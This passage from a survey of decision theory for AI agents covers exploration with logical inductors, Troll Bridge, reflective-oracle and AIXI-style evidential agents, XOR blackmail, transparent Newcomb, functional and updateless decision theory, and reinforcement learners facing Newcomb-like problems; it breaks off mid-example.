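*Predictable exploration* lets the predictor foresee the agent's experiments. A logical inductor revises its probabilities as it computes for longer, so an agent that uses one has both early and late beliefs. The agent decides early whether to explore, using a rule the predictor can follow. If it is going to experiment with taking one box, the predictor fills the box, and if it is going to experiment with taking both, she leaves the box empty. The agent then judges its options by its early beliefs,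 which put one box at about $1,000,000 and both at about $1,000, so it takes one box.

The drawback, according to *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, is that the agent cannot use what it learns later. Suppose that on one day in ten, two-boxing earns a bonus of $5,000,000, and only a long calculation reveals which days these are. The agent should take both boxes on bonus days and one box otherwise. If it did so, its early beliefs would link two-boxing with the bonus, so it would value two-boxing at nearly $5,000,000 every day and two-box on ordinary days too. If it always takes one box, it estimates from its rare experiments that two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $501,000. That is less than the $1,000,000 it gets from one-boxing, so it keeps taking one box and misses every bonus.

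Switching to the late beliefs does not help, because by then the agent knows whether it is exploring. On most days it isn't, so the action it rejects again has a probability near zero. The proposed remedy uses an idea from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing useful statistics without revealing anything about particular people. The agent adds random noise to its late information so that the result contains as much information as possible about the payoffs and none about its own action. It then combines this noisy information with its early beliefs. In the bonus problem, it could learn that today is a bonus day without learning what it is going to do.

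The proposal included a theorem that some agent of this kind does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action. The author later added a note that the article has major flaws. The theorem and the examples work only with a different measure of how much the scrambled information reveals. More seriously, the result depends heavily on which facts the agent scrambles, and scrambling many of them is not enough. A designer would have to choose the right facts in advance, which is much of what the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

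*An environment for studying counterfactuals* presents a test based on this difficulty. The agent receives accurate beliefs about its situation, along with an observation from which it can infer whether exploration will occur. It must predict the results of each action, and the environment then usually carries out the action with the best prediction. An agent that ignores the observation does fairly well but loses any other information the observation contains. If the agent updates on the observation instead, it may give some actions a probability of zero and have no way to evaluate them.

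In the comments, one reader calls exploration "a hack" and thinks an agent should rely on its natural uncertainty about what it will decide. Another asks why, in that case, nearly all algorithms for repeated gambles use exploration. One reply is that exploring makes sense in those algorithms because it gains information for later rounds, but that it doesn't make sense to force a random action in a single decision just to avoid dividing by zero. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes a similar difficulty in another design, asymptotic decision theory. There too, conditioning on an action gives the more accurate estimate of its payoff, but the estimate may be nonsense if the agent almost never takes the action.

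### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows that an agent can have a well-defined conditional estimate for every action and still reject a good one. Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading through the stream instead. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

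In the simplest version, the bad reason is faulty logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the troll acts only if those axioms contradict each other. Almost every mathematician is confident that they do not, so the agent could cross safely. The agent tries to prove what each action would yield and takes the action with the best result it can prove.

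The argument against crossing uses Löb's theorem, which is also the source of the spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem. By this theorem, a proof system can prove "if S is provable in the system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where S is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency can therefore prove 0 = 1.

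Now let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I can prove S, and that I nevertheless cross.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing yields something better than −10.
3. I have therefore proved that crossing yields two different payoffs. I can also prove that I cross, since this follows from running my program. So my axioms contradict each other.
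4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove S, then S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove S.

The agent finds the proof of S, sees that the stream yields 0, and stays off the bridge.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge *would* have exploded, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the refusal itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own axioms consistent and so cannot prove the bridge safe. One reader found the reasoning sane, because an agent that had proved it safe to cross would have proved its own consistency and so would be inconsistent. Demski replies that a chess player must work out where a move leads before calling it insane. A player who starts by assuming that only a mad player would make the move may avoid it for that reason alone.

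The version with probabilities is harder to defend. This agent assigns probability 1 to proven statements and follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and it stays off the bridge if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that the agent can prove S. Crossing then has an expected utility of −10, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if S is provable, S is true, and by Löb's theorem S is again provable.

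This agent is certain that crossing will end in disaster, whatever chance it gives to its own inconsistency. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. If it instead thought there was a 1% chance that it would be crossing for the bad reason, it would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Exploration does not help the agent if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross successfully many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. A learning program that does no logical reasoning can also fail, because every exploratory crossing ends badly. But if it initially expects crossing to go well, it crosses deliberately, finds that it was right, and keeps crossing. The logical agent, by contrast, fails whatever its initial beliefs.

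Being able to check only finitely many proofs does not reliably protect a real program from this kind of reasoning. Demski says the argument requires only that the agent respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A bounded form of Löb's theorem also exists. According to *Math for AI safety*, Critch used it to show that two copies of a program that searches only proofs up to a certain length will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, once that length is large enough.

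Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The possible inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion. The agent stays off the bridge because crossing would be a sign of the inconsistency. Designers also face a dilemma, since spurious proofs can keep an agent without the chicken rule from taking the $10, while a troll can keep an agent with the rule off a safe bridge. Demski doesn't expect such trolls to be common. He uses the case to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and simple conditioning does badly on that test.

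### Demski's ways out

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent that crosses the bridge and also avoids his Dutch book, which exploits any difference between an act's counterfactual and conditional expectations. An agent could cross by treating logical proofs less strictly, but he thinks this is unprincipled because stricter reasoning would then make its decisions worse.

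He prefers to keep the two expectations separate in the agent's design while making them agree in practice. Suppose that both put crossing at 10 and staying at 0, and that the agent chooses by the counterfactual one. In the Troll Bridge argument, if the agent proved S, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would let it pass. So a proof of S would no longer make S true, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove S. Without a proof of S, the conditional expectation also stays at 10. The two expectations differ only in the hypothetical case where the agent proves S, so the bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

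A troll could punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski thinks this troll would simply punish everyone who does not follow EDT. Since EDT agents do not cross either, no agent could get over the bridge, and refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

It is harder to explain why the two expectations should agree. Demski hopes that learning will make them agree, but his own example shows how it can fail. In a small Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the other box holds $1. Under a causal hypothesis, two-boxing always pays $1 more than one-boxing would. Under a rival hypothesis, one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. The rival correctly predicts the payoff of whichever action the agent takes, so experience ought to favour it.

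But suppose the agent takes one box and receives $10. If the causal hypothesis dominates its beliefs, it concludes that two-boxing would have paid $11. It never observes that payoff, so it can't correct the estimate, and traders who bet that two-boxing would have paid $1 probably lose their money. An agent can learn less about its counterfactual expectations when its designer constrains them less.

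Demski's other suggestion is to base decisions on conditional bets, which refund the stake when their condition is false. Traders would then lose nothing on bets about the action the agent did not take, and the rival hypothesis could win. A logical inductor normally builds a conditional bet out of ordinary ones, so a proof that crossing leads to disaster would fix the bet's price, and the troll's argument would work again. Demski would instead make conditional bets basic, so that their prices need not follow such a proof while crossing keeps turning out well. This means no longer defining conditional probability as a ratio, even where the ratio has a value. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule. Demski has not built a working version of either suggestion.

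By early 2019, Demski had already moved away from a more ambitious programme, which treated the equality of CDT and EDT as the answer to questions about untaken acts. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he recognised that all his arguments for the equality assumed that every action had a probability above zero. A perfect predictor can break that assumption, even for an agent that explores, by ensuring that the agent faces a situation only if it will take a particular action there. He proposed extending the equality to updateless decision theory, but later added a note that he no longer endorsed that direction either.

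In his 2021 proposal, he keeps only the narrower claim that the two expectations should match in real situations. In a later essay, *coherent care*, he argues for updateless choice and returns to the same obstacle. An agent with accurate beliefs about itself assigns zero probability to any action it will not choose, and unmodified EDT cannot evaluate such an action. He thinks several modifications might work but does not commit to one.

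### Agents that predict their own actions

Several recent constructions always give every action a nonzero probability. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the actions with the best expected results. It treats those actions as inputs from outside the world, so it does not regard them as evidence about the world.

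Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together as one sequence. Its own actions can therefore change its beliefs about which world it is in, which makes it a kind of evidential agent. But it may fail to learn even a trivial world in which every observation copies the preceding action. The failure requires a specially chosen, uncomputable series of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They cannot rule this out because the agent's own behaviour is too complex for any hypothesis it considers to describe.

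Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. Like Taylor's box, a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, but the questions are about plain probabilities, not conditional ones. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. An agent built on such an oracle can therefore be included in its own set of hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a predictor of this type eventually learns partial patterns, such as every second symbol copying the one before, even when the remaining symbols follow no computable rule. Joint AIXI might miss such patterns. However, Kusum's results are about prediction and do not show that an agent using the predictor will choose well.

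Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed the most complete evidential agent of this kind. Its hypotheses are whole "universes", each of which describes the agent's behaviour as well as everything around it. Let w(λ | h) be the weight the agent gives to universe λ after history h. When it considers action a, it revises the weight to

**w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)**

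Here λ(a | h) is the probability that universe λ gives to the action, and ρ(a | h) is the current weighted average of that probability over all the universes. Universes in which the agent would be likely to take the action gain weight. A causal agent would not change the weights until it observed something. Since some universes contain copies of the agent, its choice is evidence about what the copies do, and it can cooperate with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

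The design requires two properties:

- A *grain of uncertainty* means that the agent gives every possible history some probability, so it never divides by zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.
- A *grain of truth* means that the agent gives some weight to the actual universe, including itself. Its predictions then converge on the truth.

The grain of truth is much harder to secure because the requirement is circular. Adding an agent's behaviour to the list of hypotheses changes the agent's beliefs, which may change its behaviour, which may then be missing from the list. Meulemans and colleagues solved this with reflective oracles and also with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which they proved exists. They also proved that agents with a grain of truth come close to a state where each agent's policy is the best available according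 to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

That result does not guarantee good choices, because the agent's beliefs may be wrong about actions it never takes. Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident that it is in a universe where it takes the $5 and each bill pays its face value. It gives the other 0.1% to a universe where actions and payoffs are random, with payoffs of $0, $1, $5 and $10 equally likely. Only the random universe is consistent with taking the $10, so the agent expects that action to pay (0 + 1 + 5 + 10)/4 = $4, and it takes the $5 instead. A wider set of hypotheses would include universes where it takes the $10 and gets $10, but a grain of uncertainty does not ensure that they outweigh the random one.

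An agent can predict its own behaviour without being evidential. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, predicts its own behaviour but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that reflective oracles can supply the beliefs Self-AIXI needs, and notes that Self-AIXI would be a kind of causal agent under one definition of its action values. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues is evidential because it uses its own actions to update its beliefs about the rest of the world.

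Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, examined a similar evidential agent that plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions as it would any other event. This would help a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn that it tends to misbehave there and stay out.

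The same caution can make the agent miss a good opportunity. In an example called "sink or swim", an agent that swims well wants to reach another island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put 0 and drowning −100. The agent jumps only if it is more than about 91% confident that it will then swim. If it starts out less confident, it stays on shore and never discovers that it would have swum.

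Wyeth's agent never divides by zero either, since its predictor gives every finite history a positive probability. But Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives an action's probability close to zero. He offered a proof that an agent that sufficiently trusts its own future behaviour would choose almost optimally, but later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can undervalue the actions it does not take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

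## Choosing after observations and over time

The rule that an evidential agent should condition on its action leaves two questions open. The first is what counts as the action. Wyeth's agent treats its next action as a choice and its later actions as events to predict, but another evidential agent might treat everything it will do from now on as a single choice. These agents can disagree because they condition on different things. The second question is whether an agent that has already seen something relevant should judge its options by its present beliefs or by those it held before the observation.

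### The next action or the whole policy

Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that acts, makes an observation that carries some utility, and acts again, until a fixed last step. A hidden state may influence both its actions and its observations. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to such an agent. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, and e the next observation, with utility u(e). The value of a is then

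- *Action form:* V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- *Policy form:* V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, later policy) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on from there. In the action form, only the next action counts as evidence about the next observation. In the policy form, the agent's rule for all later steps counts too, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

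Under both forms the agent works backwards from the last step, so it never relies on a plan that it would later abandon. Without this restriction, an agent using the policy form could make rain look unlikely by planning to act wildly out of character whenever it rained. Working backwards rules this out because the agent would not carry out the plan once it was raining.

CDT has only one sequential form. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities as intervening on the next action, because a later action set by intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state and cannot affect an earlier observation. But a modeller must still decide which uncertainties belong to the hidden state and which are chance events in the environment, and there is no general rule for this. If the probabilities of all actions and observations stay the same,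 moving an uncertainty from one to the other makes no difference to an evidential agent, but it can change what a causal agent does.

The evidential forms differ in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Suppose the agent plans to look and then take only the opaque box, whatever is inside. Looking is no evidence about the contents, so under the action form the box has a 50% chance of being full and the plan is worth $500,000. Under the policy form, the later one-boxing already counts as evidence, so the plan is worth $990,000. However, both agents leave the box closed so that they will not end up taking both boxes, like the evidential agent that pays $1 to keep the contents hidden.

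In another example, which uses the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, the two forms lead to different choices. Half of all agents have the parasite. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4, and falling ill costs 10. Among agents who skip the doctor, the healthy ones always meet a kitten. Infected ones meet a kitten 20% of the time and otherwise fall ill at once. Infected agents stroke a kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, so an evidential agent that meets one leaves it alone, which reduces its probability of infection to 1/21. Under the action form, skipping the doctor is worth

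0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) = −4.3

and the agent pays the fee of 4. Under the policy form, skipping the doctor is worth −3.5, and the agent stays away. Everitt and colleagues explain that this agent takes its disposition not to stroke kittens as evidence of health before it has met one.

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers. In their model, an agent that falls ill at once must still take one more, meaningless action, and it takes the action named in the policy with a probability of 50%. Conditioning on the policy therefore discards half the cases of early illness. If the meaningless action were certain, the policy form would value skipping the doctor at −5.1, and both agents would pay the fee. Conditioning only on the rule "if I meet a kitten, I leave it alone" can exclude only agents who meet a kitten. Most of those are healthy, so early illness becomes more likely. The two forms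 do differ, but the looking example is better evidence of it.

### XOR blackmail

A case called XOR blackmail shows what can go wrong when an evidential agent chooses after an observation. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of these two".) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story, a greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees perfectly how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

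- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites, and the homeowner has just opened the letter. If she pays, she can be sure the house has no termites, so paying is worth −$1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure it has them, so refusing is worth −$1,000,000, and an evidential agent therefore pays.

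Now compare homeowners who would pay with homeowners who would refuse, before anybody has received a letter:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Both groups have termites equally often. Being willing to pay changes only who gets the letters and costs an average of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. A causal agent refuses because paying cannot affect the termites.

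Self-knowledge does not solve the evidential agent's problem. The tickle defence applies when a hidden cause works through the agent's desires, but here the homeowner may know her desires perfectly and still learn about the termites from what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares add that requiring acts to be ratifiable doesn't help either. They are right if the predictor foresees the act itself. But suppose it foresees only her decision, as in Jeffrey's version of Newcomb's problem. A homeowner who has decided to pay then already knows that the house is sound and that she would save $1,000 by keeping her money, so paying is not ratifiable, while refusing is.

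Switching from the action form to the policy form makes no difference, because an agent using either one takes the letter into account once it has arrived. Before the letter arrives, an evidential agent can see that a policy of refusing is better, but it also foresees that it would pay if the letter came. It would therefore pay up to $990 for a contract that bound it to refuse.

Causal agents buy such contracts too. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, and ends up with $700,000. An evidential agent declines, because it would take one box anyway.

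### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. The first holds $1,000. A predictor with 99% accuracy has put $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the second box full. The agent sees the $1,000,000. Two formal treatments published in 2023 differ on what EDT recommends.

According to MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, an evidential agent takes both boxes. It can already see the million, so its act tells it nothing more about the contents, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The trouble is that such an agent rarely sees a full box. Its average winnings are

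0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

while an agent that would leave the $1,000 beside a full box, but take it beside an empty one, averages

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) conclude that an evidential agent takes one box. They express decision problems in a diagrammatic language for random processes, in which a modeller can impose conditions such as "the prediction was right". To evaluate an act, they add the condition that the agent performs it and calculate the average utility in the cases that remain. Among all the cases where the prediction is right, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000. Their general method does not also condition on what the agent has seen, which would explain the disagreement.

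MacDermott and colleagues calculate expected utility given both the act and the observation, while Di Lavore and Román condition only on the act. The first approach is closer to what most philosophers mean by EDT, because the theory's probabilities are supposed to be the agent's current ones, and an agent looking at a million dollars is certain that it is there. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that EDT takes both boxes. Two careful formalisations of the same theory therefore lead to opposite choices because only one conditions on the observation, a detail that an informal statement of EDT can easily leave out.

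The problem also needs careful wording. Suppose an agent takes one box only when the second box is empty. A predictor that had to forecast this agent's actual choice would always be wrong, because the agent would take both boxes if the second were full and one if it were empty. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by basing the forecast on the agent's decision rule, which covers what it would do on seeing a full box even if it never sees one. This agent would take both, so the predictor correctly leaves the second box empty.

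Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 behind when the million is in plain view. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this case with Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the city, neither a causal nor an evidential agent has a reason to pay, so the driver sees through their promises and leaves them to die. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, yet the two problems have the same structure if rescue is worth $1,000,000. The driver's kindness may explain why intuitions differ, since cheating someone who saved your life is worse than outwitting a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions this sensitive to wording.

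### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

An agent that gives up $1,000 in transparent Newcomb still gets $1 million, but an agent that pays in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. The agent decides whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

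Paying now loses $100 whichever theory the agent follows, because the agent knows how the coin landed and that no reward is coming. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, uses the values from before the toss. An updateless agent therefore pays on tails, refuses the termite letter's demand and leaves the $1,000 beside a full box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this changes the usual theories in two ways. The agent must evaluate its decision rule instead of its act, and stop conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that made only the first change would still compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 when it saw the full box.

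Christiano thinks the theories fit better in a two-by-two grid than in the line people sometimes use, which runs from CDT through EDT to updateless decision theory. The grid separates whether the agent updates on its observations before it chooses from whether it treats its choice as evidence or as a cause. He gives Yudkowsky as an example of someone who accepts updatelessness but takes what Christiano would call the causal view. The verdicts in the first three columns below are from MacDermott and colleagues, and the last column follows from the sums above.

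| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates | Pays |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates | Refuses |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects | Refuses |

An updateless causal agent takes one box even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. This is compatible with the proof by Everitt and colleagues that choosing a whole policy makes no difference to CDT. They intervene on the agent's acts, which come after the prediction, while MacDermott and colleagues intervene on the rule that produces those acts, a rule that already existed when the predictor examined the agent. The updateless causal agent still defects against its copy, because physically changing its own rule would not change the copy's.

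### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to cooperate with the copy as well. Their agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function. When it imagines the function giving a different output, it also imagines a change in everything that computes or accurately models the function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. A good predictor's forecast and the copy's choice both depend on the function in this way. A lesion does not, because it does not model anyone's decision. The functional agent therefore takes one box and smokes.

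In place of do(act), the agent uses

EU(a) = E[U | do(function's output on this observation = a)]

The agent uses its observation to identify which output to set, but does not rule out the worlds in which it would have seen something else. When it sees that the second box is full and considers taking both boxes, it imagines a world in which the second box is probably empty. It values one-boxing at $990,010 and two-boxing at $11,000, the same figures as before. In XOR blackmail, a different output would change who received letters but not who had termites, so the agent refuses to pay.

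Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a more ordinary kind of blackmail. The blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, causal and evidential agents both pay, because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. She can therefore blackmail them safely. A functional agent would refuse, so she never starts the program. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) brought functional decision theory into an academic philosophy journal.

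In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that the blackmailer, who is extremely reliable but not infallible, has blackmailed a functional agent by mistake. Paying $1 would save the agent from ruin, and the agent is certain that it will never face a similar choice again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed, so it seems irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

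MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, makes the related objection that the theory violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent looking at two full boxes knows exactly what each act will pay, yet functional decision theory recommends taking the smaller sum.

Defenders answer that functional agents end up with more. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among agents who have already received a blackmail demand, or who already see a full box, those who follow CDT do better. Functional agents do better only if one also counts their greater chance of ending up in good situations. He accepts that this measure makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime, but even then, which agent does better depends on the environment, since someone might reward causal agents and punish functional ones. Yudkowsky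 and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the outcome depends on how the agent reasons and not just on what it does, though they concede that they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

Schwarz has another case that is harder to dismiss as unfair. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "no children", the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have children. Someone in his position who follows CDT has none and lives a better life.

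Schwarz thinks a designer could get most of the benefits more simply by changing what a causal agent wants. A causal agent that is too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its copy as much as itself will cooperate with it. This would not help a purely selfish agent. The altered agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise in practice.

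Functional decision theory also lacks an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so an agent whose function in fact outputs "one box" could suppose that it outputs "two boxes" and conclude both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would be full. Schwarz doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain consistent under such a supposition. It is unclear how much else should change under the supposition, such as whether the function would still give the same answers to other problems. MacAskill calls the theory deeply indeterminate, and Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats this gap as a central challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false, so the difficulty is technical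 rather than philosophical. Their answer shows that people can reason this way, but it does not provide a rule that a designer could program.

Christiano thinks the disagreement over updating is largely verbal. People who build machines want to know which decision procedure to install, and he thinks nearly everyone should favour an updateless one for that purpose. Many philosophers instead ask which act is right for an agent already in the situation, and a causal theorist can say that it would be better to be the kind of agent that doesn't do the right thing. Schwarz's remark about the engineer fits this reading, but his objection about impossible suppositions doesn't, because an engineer would face it too.

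### An updateless evidential agent

Schwarz wonders why functional decision theory needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act, which could be true or false. Updateless EDT does much the same by conditioning on the agent's decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. An agent could learn the probabilities it needs from observation, without a theory of what depends on mathematical facts. The two theories seem to disagree only about problems that some philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

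The agent still needs a way to condition on a rule. Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, considers an agent that wants to evaluate one action without updating on what it has seen. It must condition on "I do *a* if I see *o*", which is not an ordinary event. Suppose there are two possible observations and two possible actions, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. The agent now supposes that it takes the first action if it makes the first observation:

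- It could delete the one combination that this rules out and scale up the other three. Each then has a probability of 1/3, so the first observation has become less likely, although the agent's choice has no effect on what it sees. The rule about kittens made kittens less likely in the same way.
- It could move the excluded quarter to the combination of the first observation and the first action. The first observation then keeps its probability of 1/2.

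Garrabrant prefers the second method, but it prevents the agent from ever regarding its choice as changing the probability of what it observes. In transparent Newcomb, that change is the only reason to leave the $1,000. The agent might avoid this problem by treating the predictor's model of it as a second copy and conditioning on both copies' choices at once, but it would then have to know in advance where all its copies are. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the difficulty by including the decision rule in the model as a separate variable. The modeller must then specify what the rule is correlated with.

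An updateless agent also needs earlier beliefs to judge its policies by. Garrabrant gives this as his second obstacle to building an agent on a logical inductor. (The first was that such an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes.) He illustrates it with a problem similar to counterfactual mugging. The agent learns a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes either $5 or $10. A powerful predictor does not know b but can work out what the agent would do in either case. If b is 1, the agent receives a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

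If the agent learns that b is 0, no reward is available, so it takes the $10. If it learns that b is 1, it cannot change what it would have done in the other case, so it also takes the $10. It averages $10, while an agent that took the $5 when b was 0 and the $10 when b was 1 would average (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. The predictor can foresee even the agent's exploration, so bad estimates of untaken actions do not explain its lower average.

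Garrabrant thinks this situation is common. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even though this hurts her socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when she does have a secret. Poker players do much the same when they play strong and weak hands alike. The problem can also make an agent unstable. Before it learns b, an agent that foresees taking the $10 whatever b turns out to be would prefer to rewrite itself to follow a different decision theory.

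An agent with ordinary Bayesian beliefs could solve the problem by choosing a policy using its prior, the probabilities it had before learning b. A logical inductor has no such prior, because there is no way to remove one fact from its market prices and keep the rest. An agent could use the inductor's earlier prices, but it would lose everything it had worked out since, as happened to the agent that missed its bonus days. Garrabrant reports that a related design, the universal inductor, was an attempt to supply the missing prior but does not work for this purpose.

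## What learning systems and language models do where the theories disagree

Most learning systems in use have no explicit decision theory. They try actions, receive rewards and repeat what has worked well. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, points out that learning this way leads to EDT. The proof is trivial, because an agent that records its average reward after each action is estimating the expected reward given that action.

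Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem thousands of times, and the predictor correctly predicts 90% of its individual choices. Its average payoff approaches $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both boxes, so it learns to take one box without calculating what its choice is evidence of. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They report that the algorithms reach the solution with the highest expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box.

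Causal estimates are harder to learn than evidential ones. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an evidential agent can learn its estimates by watching similar agents choose, but a causal agent needs an experiment in which an outsider assigns the acts at random. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must also be unable to foresee the assignments.

### When the predictor knows only the odds

A learner's results change if the predictor knows the probability of each action but cannot foresee which one the learner will take. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is. Careful days bring fewer accidents, so the experiment favours careful driving. But if all such cars always drove carefully,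 other drivers would learn that they could cut in front of them. Journeys would take longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same feature. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows p and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The other box always holds 5. The average rewards are then:

- One box: 10p
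- Both boxes: 10p + 5

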